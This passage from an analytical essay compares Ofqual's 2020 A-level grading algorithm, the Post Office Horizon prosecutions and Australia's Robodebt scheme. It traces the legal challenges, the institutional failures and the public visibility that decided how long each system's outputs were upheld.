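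All three relied on the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act 2009, which created Ofqual's legal objectives. One is to ensure that regulated qualifications give a reliable indication of a student's knowledge, skills and understanding. The challengers argued that a grade based largely on other people's results could not do this. ITV News' *Ofqual algorithm used to calculate A-level results was 'unlawful', Labour claims* (2020) reported that Lord Falconer, a Labour peer and former lord chancellor, made the same point in a letter to Williamson and Collier. He added that without a proper assessment of each student, Ofqual could not make a proper comparison with other years.

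Ofqual had a good defence on consistency, which the same objective also requires, because schools had not all estimated grades to the same standard. It could also cite Williamson's direction. Its position on reliability was weaker, given the errors in its own trial on the 2019 results. But no students had sat exams, so a court would have had to decide how reliable grades could be that year and whether the schools' estimates would have met the standard any better.

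Curtis Parfitt-Ford also relied on data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are made solely by automated means. On his fundraising page, he wrote that it was unlawful to give an algorithm so much power over young people's futures. The dispute would probably have been about whether the grades were decided solely by automated means. Ofqual could have cited the teachers' rankings as human involvement. A student in a large class could have replied that no person had judged whether their own work deserved a B or a C. The GDPR also requires personal data to be processed fairly, whether or not a decision is automated, which gave Parfitt-Ford a second argument if the first failed.

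The claim of irrationality was harder to win. A court will overturn a decision as irrational only if no reasonable public body could have made it, or if the reasoning behind it contains a serious flaw. In a 22-page letter, Parfitt-Ford called the system "irrational, arbitrary" and said that it ignored relevant considerations, according to Lawyer Monthly's *A-Level Students Launch Legal Challenge Against Ofqual* (2020). Ofqual could reply that it had consulted the public, taken expert advice and compared eleven versions of the model. An unusual result for one student would not have made the whole method irrational.

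The appeal rules were easier to challenge. A student with Michael's grades could not appeal on the ground that they did not reflect his ability, which Good Law Project's lawyers called procedurally unfair. Ofqual argued that an appeal needed objective evidence, not just a student's feeling that the grade was wrong. But its board had accepted on 4 August that some students would get unreliable grades and that appeals were the only way to correct them. The challengers could not quote this, because Ofqual did not publish the minutes until October.

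No court ruled on any of these arguments, so it remained unclear whether a public body may grade individuals in this way. Parfitt-Ford's lawyers were less than 24 hours from filing their claim when the government gave way, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *U-turn on A-level algorithm in wake of JR threats*. The reversal gave the students the grades they were asking for and left no decision for a judge to overturn. Good Law Project claimed much of the credit. The board took legal advice throughout the week, but Ofqual redacted it, so it is impossible to say how much the threat of court affected the vote.

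### What remained of the model

The GCSE results came out on 20 August under the same rule as the A levels. Ofqual also had to deal with vocational qualifications, which had not used the DCP model, though some had used schools' estimates and past results. Ofqual's board met on 18 August to discuss what the change meant for these qualifications (Ofqual, 2020). The exam board Pearson withdrew its vocational results to regrade them, and about 200,000 students learned the day before results day that theirs would be late.

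The model still determined some grades after it was withdrawn. Students kept the higher of the model's grade and their school's estimate, so about 2% of A-level grades stayed above the estimate. Removing them would have meant lowering the grades of students who had done nothing wrong, a few days after they received them. The model therefore kept its authority only where its grade was higher than the school's estimate. As a result, national grades rose slightly more than if Ofqual had awarded every student the school's estimate.

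Ofqual dropped mock appeals because no student could now receive a grade below their school's estimate. Students could still appeal on the original grounds or complain of bias or discrimination. The autumn exams went ahead for anyone who wanted to improve a grade, with A-level papers in October and GCSE papers in November. Collier resigned on 25 August, and Taylor stood down in December.

The government cancelled exams again in January 2021 and asked teachers to decide the grades, with light checks by the exam boards and no statistical model to adjust them. The share of A-level grades at A or above reached 44.3%, compared with 25.2% in 2019. Williamson told the inquiry that the second year had worked very well because teachers had been able to collect evidence for their grades. The approach avoided another dispute over an algorithm, but it produced even more of the grade inflation that Ofqual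 had designed the 2020 model to prevent.

Exams returned in 2022. Jo Saxton, chief regulator since the previous September, thought an immediate return to 2019 standards would damage public confidence, so Ofqual brought grades down over two years. Schools Week's *Ofqual boss 'signals anxiety' to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reports that her successor, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 that AI was not yet ready to be the sole marker of students' work because it still made mistakes and was hard to challenge.

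## How Horizon and Robodebt outputs were upheld for years

Subpostmasters complained about Horizon within months of its installation in their branches, and government lawyers in Australia questioned the legal basis of Robodebt before the scheme began. For years, officials in both countries kept acting on the computer's figures and left the people affected to disprove them. The contracts, rules of evidence and review procedures around each system allowed this.

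### How a branch came to show a shortfall

Counter staff entered every sale, pension payment and bill payment into a Horizon terminal, and the software calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period (a week until 2005, about a month afterwards), the subpostmaster counted the cash and typed in the total, and the screen showed any shortfall.

Theft or mistakes at the counter caused some shortfalls, and Horizon itself caused others. In 2015 a subpostmistress in Dalmellington, in south-west Scotland, was recording £8,000 in cash for a small outlying branch when the screen froze. She pressed the key several more times, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. She could describe the fault because she had watched it happen, but someone who found the same shortfall at the end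 of the month would have seen only a list of ordinary-looking transactions.

Fujitsu held the detailed transaction logs and a list of known faults, which subpostmasters could not check. Fujitsu staff could also alter a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

### From shortfall to debt

The standard contract in use when Horizon arrived made subpostmasters responsible for losses due to their own "negligence, carelessness or error", and for all losses their assistants caused. The Post Office therefore needed to show that money was missing and that the subpostmaster or an assistant was to blame. In practice, it treated the shortfall Horizon showed as a debt the subpostmaster owed. Mr Justice Fraser ruled in March 2019, in the subpostmasters' High Court group claim, that the contract did not allow this.

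The accounting procedure made shortfalls hard to dispute. Until 2005, subpostmasters could move a disputed shortfall into a suspense account during an investigation. The Post Office then removed that option. Subpostmasters now had to choose on screen between paying at once and "settling centrally", which meant that the Post Office would collect the money later, and there was no button for disputing the figure. Those who did neither could not close the month's accounts, and so could not continue trading. Some settled centrally and then telephoned the helpline to object, but the Post Office's records often showed an accepted debt, and the Post Office deducted the money from their pay.

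People who could not afford to pay could instead keep the branch open by declaring cash that was not there and hoping the error would correct itself the following month. That could amount to false accounting, a criminal offence. A fault in the software could therefore lead an honest person to sign a false statement, which the Post Office then used as evidence of dishonesty.

### The presumption that computers work

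Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended abolishing this rule because it thought most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. Parliament's repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon. Courts then relied on an older presumption that a machine was working properly at the relevant time unless there was evidence otherwise.

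Horizon's faults often did not fit the Law Commission's description. A duplicated transaction looked like any other, and when a subpostmaster reported a shortfall, the Post Office could say that they had typed something wrong.

Reasonable people still defend the presumption. Courts handle huge numbers of phone records and emails, and trials would be much slower if prosecutors had to prove that every device was reliable. A defendant can rebut the presumption, and a prosecutor must disclose material that might help the defence. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, it blamed the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose. On this view, the presumption did little harm until a prosecutor failed in those duties.

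Critics reply that defendants need to know what might be wrong with a system before they can ask for the right documents. The Horizon cases support this argument, because the defendants did not have the list of known faults and the organisation prosecuting them had strong reasons not to look for it. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the rule.

### The Post Office as prosecutor

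In England and Wales any person or company can bring a private prosecution, and few other organisations used this right as much as the Post Office. Its own investigators questioned subpostmasters and its own lawyers decided whether to charge them, so nobody outside the organisation had to decide whether a shortfall shown by Horizon was enough evidence of theft. The Post Office then tried to recover the missing money from the subpostmasters.

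However, an outside prosecutor might not have been enough of a safeguard. Scotland's public prosecutors also brought cases based on Horizon. The UK's benefits department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). Outside prosecutors had the same figures, and the same assurances from the Post Office that the figures were reliable.

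Many defendants pleaded guilty. Jo Hamilton, who ran the village shop and post office in South Warnborough, Hampshire, saw a shortfall double as she followed the helpline's instructions. The Post Office charged her with stealing about £36,000, then dropped the theft charge when she admitted false accounting and repaid the money. Its lawyers would not accept a plea that blamed the computer, so anyone who later looked at her case would have found a confession and no mention of Horizon.

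City AM reported from the public inquiry that only 50 to 60 of the people the Post Office and others prosecuted escaped conviction, and about 236 went to prison. The high conviction rate partly reflected guilty pleas from people who faced prison and could not show what had gone wrong, so it was weaker evidence than usual that the prosecutors had chosen their cases well.

### The first objections

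Alan Bates ran a post office in Llandudno, north Wales. In December 2000, weeks after the branch received Horizon, he reported an unexplained shortfall of about £6,000. He traced most of it to duplicated entries and refused to pay the rest. In 2003 the Post Office ended his contract with three months' notice and gave no reason, as the contract allowed. It did not pursue him for the money.

The Post Office had expert evidence against Horizon at about the same time. It had sued Julie Wolstenholme, a former subpostmistress in Cleveleys, Lancashire, for the return of its equipment, and she blamed Horizon for her difficulties. The two sides jointly appointed a computer expert, Jason Coyne, who concluded that the technology at her branch was "clearly defective". The Post Office disputed his opinion, and in 2004 it paid her to settle under a confidentiality agreement, so other subpostmasters with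 the same complaint could not learn that an independent expert had supported her.

Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, had called the helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. When the Post Office sued him for about £26,000, he defended himself without a lawyer or an expert. The judge ruled in January 2007 that Horizon was working properly in all material respects and that the losses were real. Castleton also had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of more than £300,000, and he went bankrupt.

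The two cases ended differently largely because Wolstenholme had expert evidence and Castleton did not. Castleton's defeat gave the Post Office a public judgment in Horizon's favour, while its settlement with Wolstenholme stayed private. Over time, lawyers and managers could cite a growing list of successful cases as proof that the system worked.

In 2010 the Post Office asked Rod Ismay, a senior accounting manager, to respond to the criticism that followed Computer Weekly's first article. He later told the public inquiry that his task was to collect the reasons for confidence in Horizon, not to investigate it. He advised against an independent review, warning that the Post Office would have to disclose it in court and would have to stop all its prosecutions if it appeared to doubt its own system.

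Two months later a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmistress from West Byfleet in Surrey, of stealing more than £74,000. Her lawyers had challenged Horizon's reliability, and a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. She was pregnant when the judge sent her to prison for 15 months. A Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would discourage other defendants from attacking Horizon.

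### The Second Sight review

The Post Office agreed to an outside review in 2012, after a group of MPs led by James Arbuthnot pressed it to re-examine their constituents' cases. It appointed Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants. In an interim report in July 2013, the firm said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, but it described two faults that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office emphasised the first finding and said the review supported its confidence in the system.

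Both statements could be true. Horizon handled millions of transactions a day, so a fault in 76 branches was rare. But when a subpostmaster was accused of theft, it mattered whether the figures for that branch were correct, and the Post Office had been telling courts in individual cases that they could rely on Horizon.

A week after the interim report, Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, told it that the Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence in several trials had not told the courts about faults he knew of. In Clarke's view, this had put the Post Office in breach of its duties as a prosecutor. The Post Office's lawyers reviewed old cases and disclosed some material to some of those convicted. They did not disclose Clarke's advice, which Misra and others saw only in 2020, during their appeals.

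The Post Office also set up a mediation scheme for subpostmasters, about 150 of whom applied. Second Sight investigated their complaints and found that Post Office investigators had often failed to establish why money was missing before accusing someone. The Post Office disputed this. In March 2015 it closed the committee that oversaw the scheme and ended Second Sight's contract, shortly before the firm finished its last report.

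A new chairman, Tim Parker, then asked Jonathan Swift, a leading barrister, to examine how the Post Office had handled the complaints. In early 2016 Swift recommended more work, including on remote access to branch accounts. That spring Bates and other subpostmasters began a High Court claim. In response, the Post Office took its lawyers' advice and stopped Parker's follow-up work, which might have reached the same answer sooner than the court did.

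By then, according to the public inquiry, people inside the Post Office had known for years that Horizon could go wrong. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports the inquiry's conclusion that several senior staff knew the original version, in use until 2010, was capable of error. Some employees also knew of faults in its replacement.

### The judgment of December 2019

The High Court group eventually included 555 claimants. The Post Office lost the first main ruling, on the contract, in March 2019. Halfway through the second trial, it asked Mr Justice Fraser to withdraw from the case, arguing that he appeared biased. He refused, and the Court of Appeal denied permission to appeal.

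The second trial was about the software. The claimants' expert, Coyne, who had examined the Cleveleys branch 15 years earlier, searched Fujitsu's internal records for faults. The Post Office's expert relied heavily on statistics to argue that software faults could explain only a very small part of the claimants' losses. The judge did not accept those calculations.

Mr Justice Fraser found in his judgment of 16 December 2019 that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. He compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat".

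The Post Office agreed to settle the claim for about £58 million a few days before the judgment came out, and most of the money went on legal fees. Computer Weekly had written about the claimants' problems for ten years, and a group of MPs had pressed the Post Office for seven. Unlike the magazine or the MPs, the judge could order the Post Office and Fujitsu to hand over documents, and their witnesses had to answer questions about them in court.

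### Quashing the convictions

The judgment did not overturn any convictions, so each convicted subpostmaster still had to appeal, and many did not want to go back to court. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal helped by calling the prosecutions in such cases "an affront to the conscience of the court". Even so, courts had overturned only about 100 convictions by the start of 2024. That January, more than 10 million people watched the first week of a television drama about Bates.

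In May 2024, Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland for theft, fraud, false accounting and similar offences allegedly committed between September 1996 and the end of 2018 at branches that used Horizon. Scotland passed its own law. Some lawyers objected that Parliament was overruling the courts and would probably clear a few guilty people. Ministers accepted both points but thought individual appeals would take too long. The government asked people to sign a statement of innocence before they received compensation.

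The Ministry of Justice has quashed 611 convictions under the Act, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). Another 174 people had not answered its letters, and a solicitor for the victims said that many were too traumatised or mistrustful to reply. The Act left out the benefits department's prosecutions, which the department was still reviewing in July 2026. MPs on the Business and Trade Committee have raised concerns about Capture, an accounting program that some branches used before Horizon.

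By July 2026, the public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, had reported on the harm to victims and on compensation but had not yet published its findings on who was responsible. It heard from 59 people who had considered suicide because of their treatment, and Williams thought there was a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves for that reason. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that police have interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution and hope to send files to prosecutors in early 2028.

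### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Centrelink, which pays welfare benefits. Robodebt compared the earnings that claimants had reported to Centrelink with a fortnightly average of their yearly income. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme was meant to find and recover suspected overpayments to people who had under-reported their earnings. The Commission investigated the conduct of six people involved.

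In this example, a person earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting no earnings for that period. In the table, the benefit is A$530 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The real rules were more complicated, but these figures are close enough to show the effect.

| Fortnights | Real earnings | Averaged earnings | Benefit paid | Benefit after averaging | Debt per fortnight |
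|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–13, in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | none | none | none |
| 14–26, on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$530 | A$80 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$5,850. The department could add a 10% recovery fee, bringing the total to A$6,435. The average is wrong by A$1,000 in every fortnight, too low in the first half of the year and too high in the second. These errors cancel out over the year but not in the debt, because the person claimed benefit only in the fortnights when the average was too high.

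A second person might earn A$1,000 every fortnight, for the same yearly total of A$26,000, but claim benefit for the last 13 fortnights and hide the earnings. This person really would owe A$5,850. The tax office's figure is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which of the two was honest.

The Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt in 2022 and 2023 concluded that averaging did not follow the calculation method required by the Social Security Act 1991 and often produced wrong results.

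### How silence became a debt

A mismatch between the tax data and a claimant's reports is a sensible reason to ask questions. Before Robodebt, staff checked such mismatches by hand and often asked the employer for pay records, which the department could legally demand. The online system moved that work to the claimant. The department could then start up to 20,000 reviews a week, about as many as it had previously done in a year.

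The system used the average if the claimant did not reply or could not prove it wrong. Many of the letters went to old addresses. The person in the example would have to prove they had earned nothing in 13 particular fortnights, for example with a letter from a former employer. The department looked back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, and from January 2017 the six-year limit on recovering such debts no longer applied.

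The department needed evidence of a debt before it could demand repayment. A failure to reply to its letter was not evidence, because it did not show what the person had earned in a given fortnight. Officials could argue that anyone who received the letter and had a good answer would give it, but people could also fail to reply because the letter had not arrived, or because they were ill or had lost their payslips.

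Once the department had recorded a debt, it could take money from later benefits or tax refunds and use private debt collectors. In 2017 it took A$11,500 without warning from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). The government raised about A$1.73 billion in false debts against some 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a royal commission.

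### Warnings before the scheme began

The Department of Human Services first set out the scheme in a June 2014 internal minute that did not mention the law as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, sought advice and was told in November 2014 that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports. The government could have changed the law, dropped averaging or sought an outside opinion.

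Instead the proposal went forward without the objection. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, authorised the two departments to develop it. Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, told his counterparts at Social Services that the new system would not involve averaging. The anti-corruption body found in 2026 that he knew this was untrue and had deliberately misled them.

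On 25 March 2015 a cabinet committee on spending approved the proposal, one of 51 that the social services portfolio submitted for that year's budget. The paper did not mention averaging or the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was not satisfied that Withnell had intended to mislead the ministers themselves. It thought colleagues might have persuaded him by late February that the scheme needed no new law. A pilot began later that year, and the online system followed in 2016.

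An official could honestly have reached that view, because Centrelink had long used averaging in some cases and the new scheme looked like a faster version of existing practice. But the department had used averages alongside other checks, and the question for lawyers was whether an average alone could establish a debt. The ministers could not ask that question without knowing that the scheme used averages.

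### The Ombudsman's report

By the end of 2016, claimants, journalists and lawyers were publicly criticising the debts. The department paused the system in January 2017 to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government bodies, began an inquiry.

The Ombudsman's staff met officials from Social Services on 16 January. The Royal Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of the department, did not tell the Ombudsman's staff about the 2014 legal advice. On 23 February the department left the advice out of its answer to the Ombudsman's first written request. The Ombudsman asked again, and on 1 March the department sent it with newer advice that was more favourable to averaging. The Royal Commission later concluded that the newer advice was wrong and that the lawyer who wrote it had been under pressure.

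The covering explanation made the old advice look out of date. It claimed that Human Services had changed its plans for averaging in 2015, that Social Services had then dropped its view that the law needed changing, and that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. The anti-corruption body found that Wilson knew these statements were misleading and had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating consistently with the law and policy. The report criticised the letters and the help available to claimants, but the department could fix these without giving up averaging. The department then resumed the scheme. Ministers and officials could now answer legal criticism by citing an independent investigator, although the investigator had relied on the department's own account of its legal position.

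The Ombudsman's office shares some of the blame. It had the 2014 legal advice before it reported and could have asked for the instructions given to the lawyers, which would have shown that they had been considering much the same scheme. Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes criticised the office for this and listed it among several institutional checks that had failed to hinder the scheme, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

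### Rulings that nobody appealed

Claimants could also ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review a debt. On 8 March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman reported, Terry Carney, a tribunal member and law professor, ruled that averaging did not prove that a claimant owed anything. In his view, Centrelink had to prove the debt, and it could use its own powers to obtain pay records if it needed them. He told The Canberra Times, in *Like reading your own obituary*, that he had thought the issue was simple from the beginning.

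Carney made five such rulings, and other members reached similar conclusions. A Labor minister later said, in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, that the tribunal had rejected averaging in at least 424 cases. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme.

These rulings came from the tribunal's first tier, which sat in private, a Federal Court judge explained in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Federal Court of Australia). The tribunal did not normally publish them, and each one decided only a single claimant's debt. An appeal to the second tier would have led to a published decision that other claimants could use. By not appealing, the department lost individual debts but kept using the method. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish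 first-tier decisions that raise important points of law.

Carney published his argument in a law journal in 2018, after he had left the tribunal. That August, the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services draft advice that averaging could not lawfully establish a debt. The department never asked the firm to finalise the advice, and no one had to act on a draft. The Royal Commission later recommended that departments either complete a draft opinion within three months or record why they had not.

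### The Federal Court and the end of averaging

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took the argument to the Federal Court in 2019. It first acted for Madeleine Masterton, a nurse with a debt of about A$4,000. After she sued, the department recalculated her debt as zero and could then argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Victoria Legal Aid then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken towards a debt of about A$2,750.

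The government could no longer choose which rulings to act on, because a Federal Court judgment against averaging would be public and apply to every debt of the same kind. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser on such cases, told it that parts of the averaging process did not comply with social security law. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

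Eight days later the court, with the government's agreement, declared Amato's debt invalid. The official who raised it had no evidence that could show she owed the money. The court did not need to hear full argument because the government had accepted the legal point its own lawyers had raised five years earlier.

In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised that June. After the Royal Commission's findings, the claimants sought more compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

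Holding individuals responsible took longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in July 2023. The following June, the anti-corruption commission declined to investigate because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*. It reversed that decision and opened an investigation in April 2025.

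On 11 March 2026 it announced that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four, including Morrison. It applied the civil standard of proof, and neither official has faced a criminal charge. Both made important admissions to the investigators, but prosecutors cannot legally use those answers in a criminal trial. The investigators thought that, without the admissions, a jury could reasonably believe that Wilson had not left out the advice herself and had not known that the explanation was misleading. They therefore did not refer either case to prosecutors.

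## Who was affected and how visible the harm was

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme harmed more people than the exam model did and lasted about 300 times as long, so the number of victims cannot explain why the exam grades lost their authority quickly and the Robodebt debts did not. The exam boards lowered about 281,000 A-level grades. Assuming three subjects per student, about 239,000 students received grades, and at least 93,000 of them had one or more lowered. Robodebt raised false debts against some 433,000 people. Horizon has far fewer known victims, with about 1,000 people prosecuted and about 10,000 eligible for compensation, according to the public inquiry's 2025 estimate.

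The groups differed more in who they were, how easily they could find one another and who was willing to speak for them.

| System | People harmed | Social position | Contact with one another | Who spoke for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam grades | At least 93,000 of about 239,000 students | 18-year-olds from every kind of school | Within hours | Parents, teachers, MPs, campaigning lawyers |
| Horizon | About 1,000 prosecuted, about 10,000 eligible for compensation | Small shopkeepers, often well known locally | Little before 2009 | A few MPs and journalists, while their own federation backed the Post Office |
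| Robodebt | Some 433,000 | Current and former benefit claimants | Online, from about January 2017 | Legal aid lawyers, welfare charities, opposition politicians |

### One morning, or one branch at a time

Every August, photographers and television crews film students at English schools opening their results. Schools Week recalled that in 2020 the usual pictures of teenagers jumping for joy gave way to pictures of teenagers in tears. Students could compare grades with their friends the same morning. Their teachers saw the results of whole classes and could spot patterns that no single student could, such as a strong group in which nobody had got an A*. Ofqual also published the national totals that day, so anyone with a lowered grade soon knew that nearly four in ten grades had been lowered.

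People protested almost at once. By 19 August, a parliamentary petition against using past data to calculate grades had gained more than 144,000 signatures since results day, according to the Commons Petitions Committee's letter to Williamson (2020). Another, calling for teachers' grades, had more than 30,000. Hundreds of students gathered outside the Department for Education to chant against the algorithm, Kolkman (2020) writes in *F**k the algorithm*.

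Unlike students on results day, subpostmasters encountered the harm separately, each seeing a shortfall on a screen in their own branch. Only the Post Office and Fujitsu could tell how many other branches had the same problem. Many subpostmasters later told the public inquiry that helpline staff or investigators had assured them nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. Jo Hamilton, the Hampshire shopkeeper who pleaded guilty to false accounting, was among those told this. It was untrue, but subpostmasters could not check it on their own, and some began to suspect their staff or relatives of stealing. In 2009, ten years after the first branches received the software, Alan Bates and others held the first meeting of what became the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance.

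Robodebt claimants received their letters on different dates, and each letter concerned one person's income in particular years. The early letters were so unclear that claimants could easily mistake an averaging error for their own mistake. Even so, claimants found one another much faster than the subpostmasters had. Around the New Year of 2017, volunteers set up a website and hashtag, #NotMyDebt, and began collecting anonymous accounts from people with false debts, but the scheme ran for almost three more years.

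Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, looked for such patterns in 40 campaigns against algorithmic systems, 24 of which ended with an organisation abandoning the system. Organisations abandoned consumer products faster than systems that governments and others used on people who might not know about them. Widely seen criticism was more likely to get a prompt answer, and complaints that an organisation resolved privately were less likely to change anything. The Post Office's confidential settlement with Julie Wolstenholme and the unpublished tribunal rulings on Robodebt fit this last pattern. The researchers chose cases with enough public documents to build a timeline, so their sample leaves out campaigns that nobody reported.

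### The second grade

A student with a calculated C might have been given a B by their own school. Ofqual had forbidden schools to reveal these grades before results day, but afterwards students could ask for them. Three days before the results, *A-Levels 2020* (2020), a guide from the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, warned students that their school might delay telling them. Many did find out, and when Anders, Macmillan and colleagues (2021) surveyed young people that winter for *Pupils with graduate parents received an unfair advantage in their A-level results*, they could ask A-level students which of their two grades had been higher.

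Subpostmasters and Robodebt claimants also had figures of their own. A subpostmaster could count the cash in the till and keep paper records, and a claimant might still have payslips. But officials could dismiss these figures because they came from the person under suspicion. A student's second grade came from teachers, two of whom had signed it. The school had submitted it at Ofqual's request, and the exam boards held it alongside the calculated grade. Ofqual was right that teachers' grades were too generous on average, but it could not tell a particular student that their own grade was too generous.

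For most Robodebt debts, the employer's payroll records contained an equally independent figure. But the department now left it to claimants to find those records, so in many cases nobody compared the averaged figure with the correct one.

Students could compare their calculated grade with their teacher's, but a difference between the two did not prove that the model was wrong. In a normal year, a student who misses a predicted A has an exam script to look at, and nobody says that they had earned the A. In 2020 every downgrade looked like a loss, including the many that corrected an over-optimistic estimate. Some of the harm that people saw in August therefore came from asking teachers for grades and then not using them. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's former chair, later told Schools Week that the mistake was to think it reasonable to disrupt people's lives on the basis of an estimate, and that there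 had been "a failure to realise how insulting this was".

### What outsiders could check

Some outsiders understood the model well before results day. On 18 June the independent analyst Dennis Sherwood wrote that the boards would have been more honest if they had told each school how many of each grade it could have and asked it to fill in the names. In an imaginary letter, he allotted a school with 53 geography students four A*s, ten As and fifteen Bs. HEPI quoted him in its guide on 10 August and added that the method judged students on "the merits of previous cohorts from the same school", which was a fair description for any large class.

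These critics had little information to work with. HEPI's *Ofqual’s Summer Symposium, Slide 12* (2020), published on 26 July, examines a single slide from an Ofqual event at length. It criticises the slide for laying out its tables inconsistently and for comparing schools' A-level grades only with 2019, although the model would probably use three years of results. An outsider could infer the general approach from such material but could not recalculate a school's grades.

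Ofqual published its full account of the method on 13 August. Kolkman writes that experts who read it criticised the model's low accuracy and the lack of any margin of error around the grades, while the wider public objected to particular unfair results. The technical criticism spread quickly. One tweet from results day, arguing that Ofqual's algorithm could not be applied to small groups, drew 5,517 likes and retweets. It is one of 18,239 tweets about the model that Heaton, Nichele and colleagues (2023) analysed in *The algorithm will screw you*.

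Kolkman concludes that checks on an algorithm achieve little unless a "critical audience" takes an interest, and that the A-level model had one because thousands of people felt its effects directly. He adds that systems which harm only small groups rarely get such media attention. He was writing nine days after the reversal and about a single case, but the summer's events support him. Sherwood's criticism was public and largely correct in June, yet the model was kept for two more months. By August the same criticism had real examples behind it, and a student with an A* from their teachers and a calculated B was much harder to ignore than a hypothetical geography class. MacNamara thought the DfE's concern beforehand had been about "the sector and the process and not the pupils and parents", which may be why an objection to the process alone had so little effect.

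The harm was also easier to see because it could be explained simply. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on algorithmic bias, accepts that adjusting teachers' grades using a school's past results was reasonable, but argues that the unfairness came from making individual students' grades follow the school's record so closely. Most people could understand that objection without reading about match rates or harmonic means.

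Robodebt is a problem for this account, because its method was much simpler than Ofqual's. It was easy to see that dividing a year's income by 26 does not show what someone earned in a given fortnight. Journalists, lawyers and claimants had explained the error publicly by early 2017, so the scheme had a critical audience too.

### Nearly three years in the news

Robodebt was a national story from January 2017. The Senate's community affairs committee held its own inquiry and recommended in June that the government suspend the system until it was fair to claimants. The government kept it running. Ministers cited the Ombudsman, and they could also claim that the complaints came from people who had taken money they were not entitled to, a defence Williamson did not have.

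In December 2016 Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, said on television that the government would track down people who owed money and that some might end up in prison. In February 2017 the writer Andie Fox published an article criticising Centrelink's treatment of her. The government gave a journalist details of her dealings with the agency, and a newspaper printed them. The Royal Commission later found that Tudge had abused his power by using claimants' information in the media to distract from and discourage criticism of the scheme. Tudge rejected the finding. Whatever his intention, other claimants had good reason to hesitate before giving their names to a reporter.

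Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, thought the hostility went beyond one minister. She wrote that politicians largely set public attitudes to people on welfare, and that they should stop presenting taxpayers and welfare recipients as opponents. In her view, the scheme made many people feel like criminals.

Other systems have also outlasted wide publicity. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes and concluded that coalitions and visibility help but can fail when the institution has strong reasons to continue. In São Paulo, campaigners against facial recognition on the metro were organised and visible, but the authorities kept defending the system as a public safety measure. By contrast, Johnson and colleagues describe a tool for screening reports of child neglect that officials in Oregon had used for four years and dropped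 two weeks after the Associated Press wrote about it. A US senator had contacted the department straight after the article to ask about racial bias.

### Who came under suspicion

The Post Office's shortfalls and the Robodebt debts implied that somebody had stolen, been careless or lied about their income, which made the person best placed to dispute the figure less believable. A low exam grade does not imply that anyone was dishonest. If the model's defenders suspected anyone, it was teachers, and the examples they had gathered before results day were of over-generous schools.

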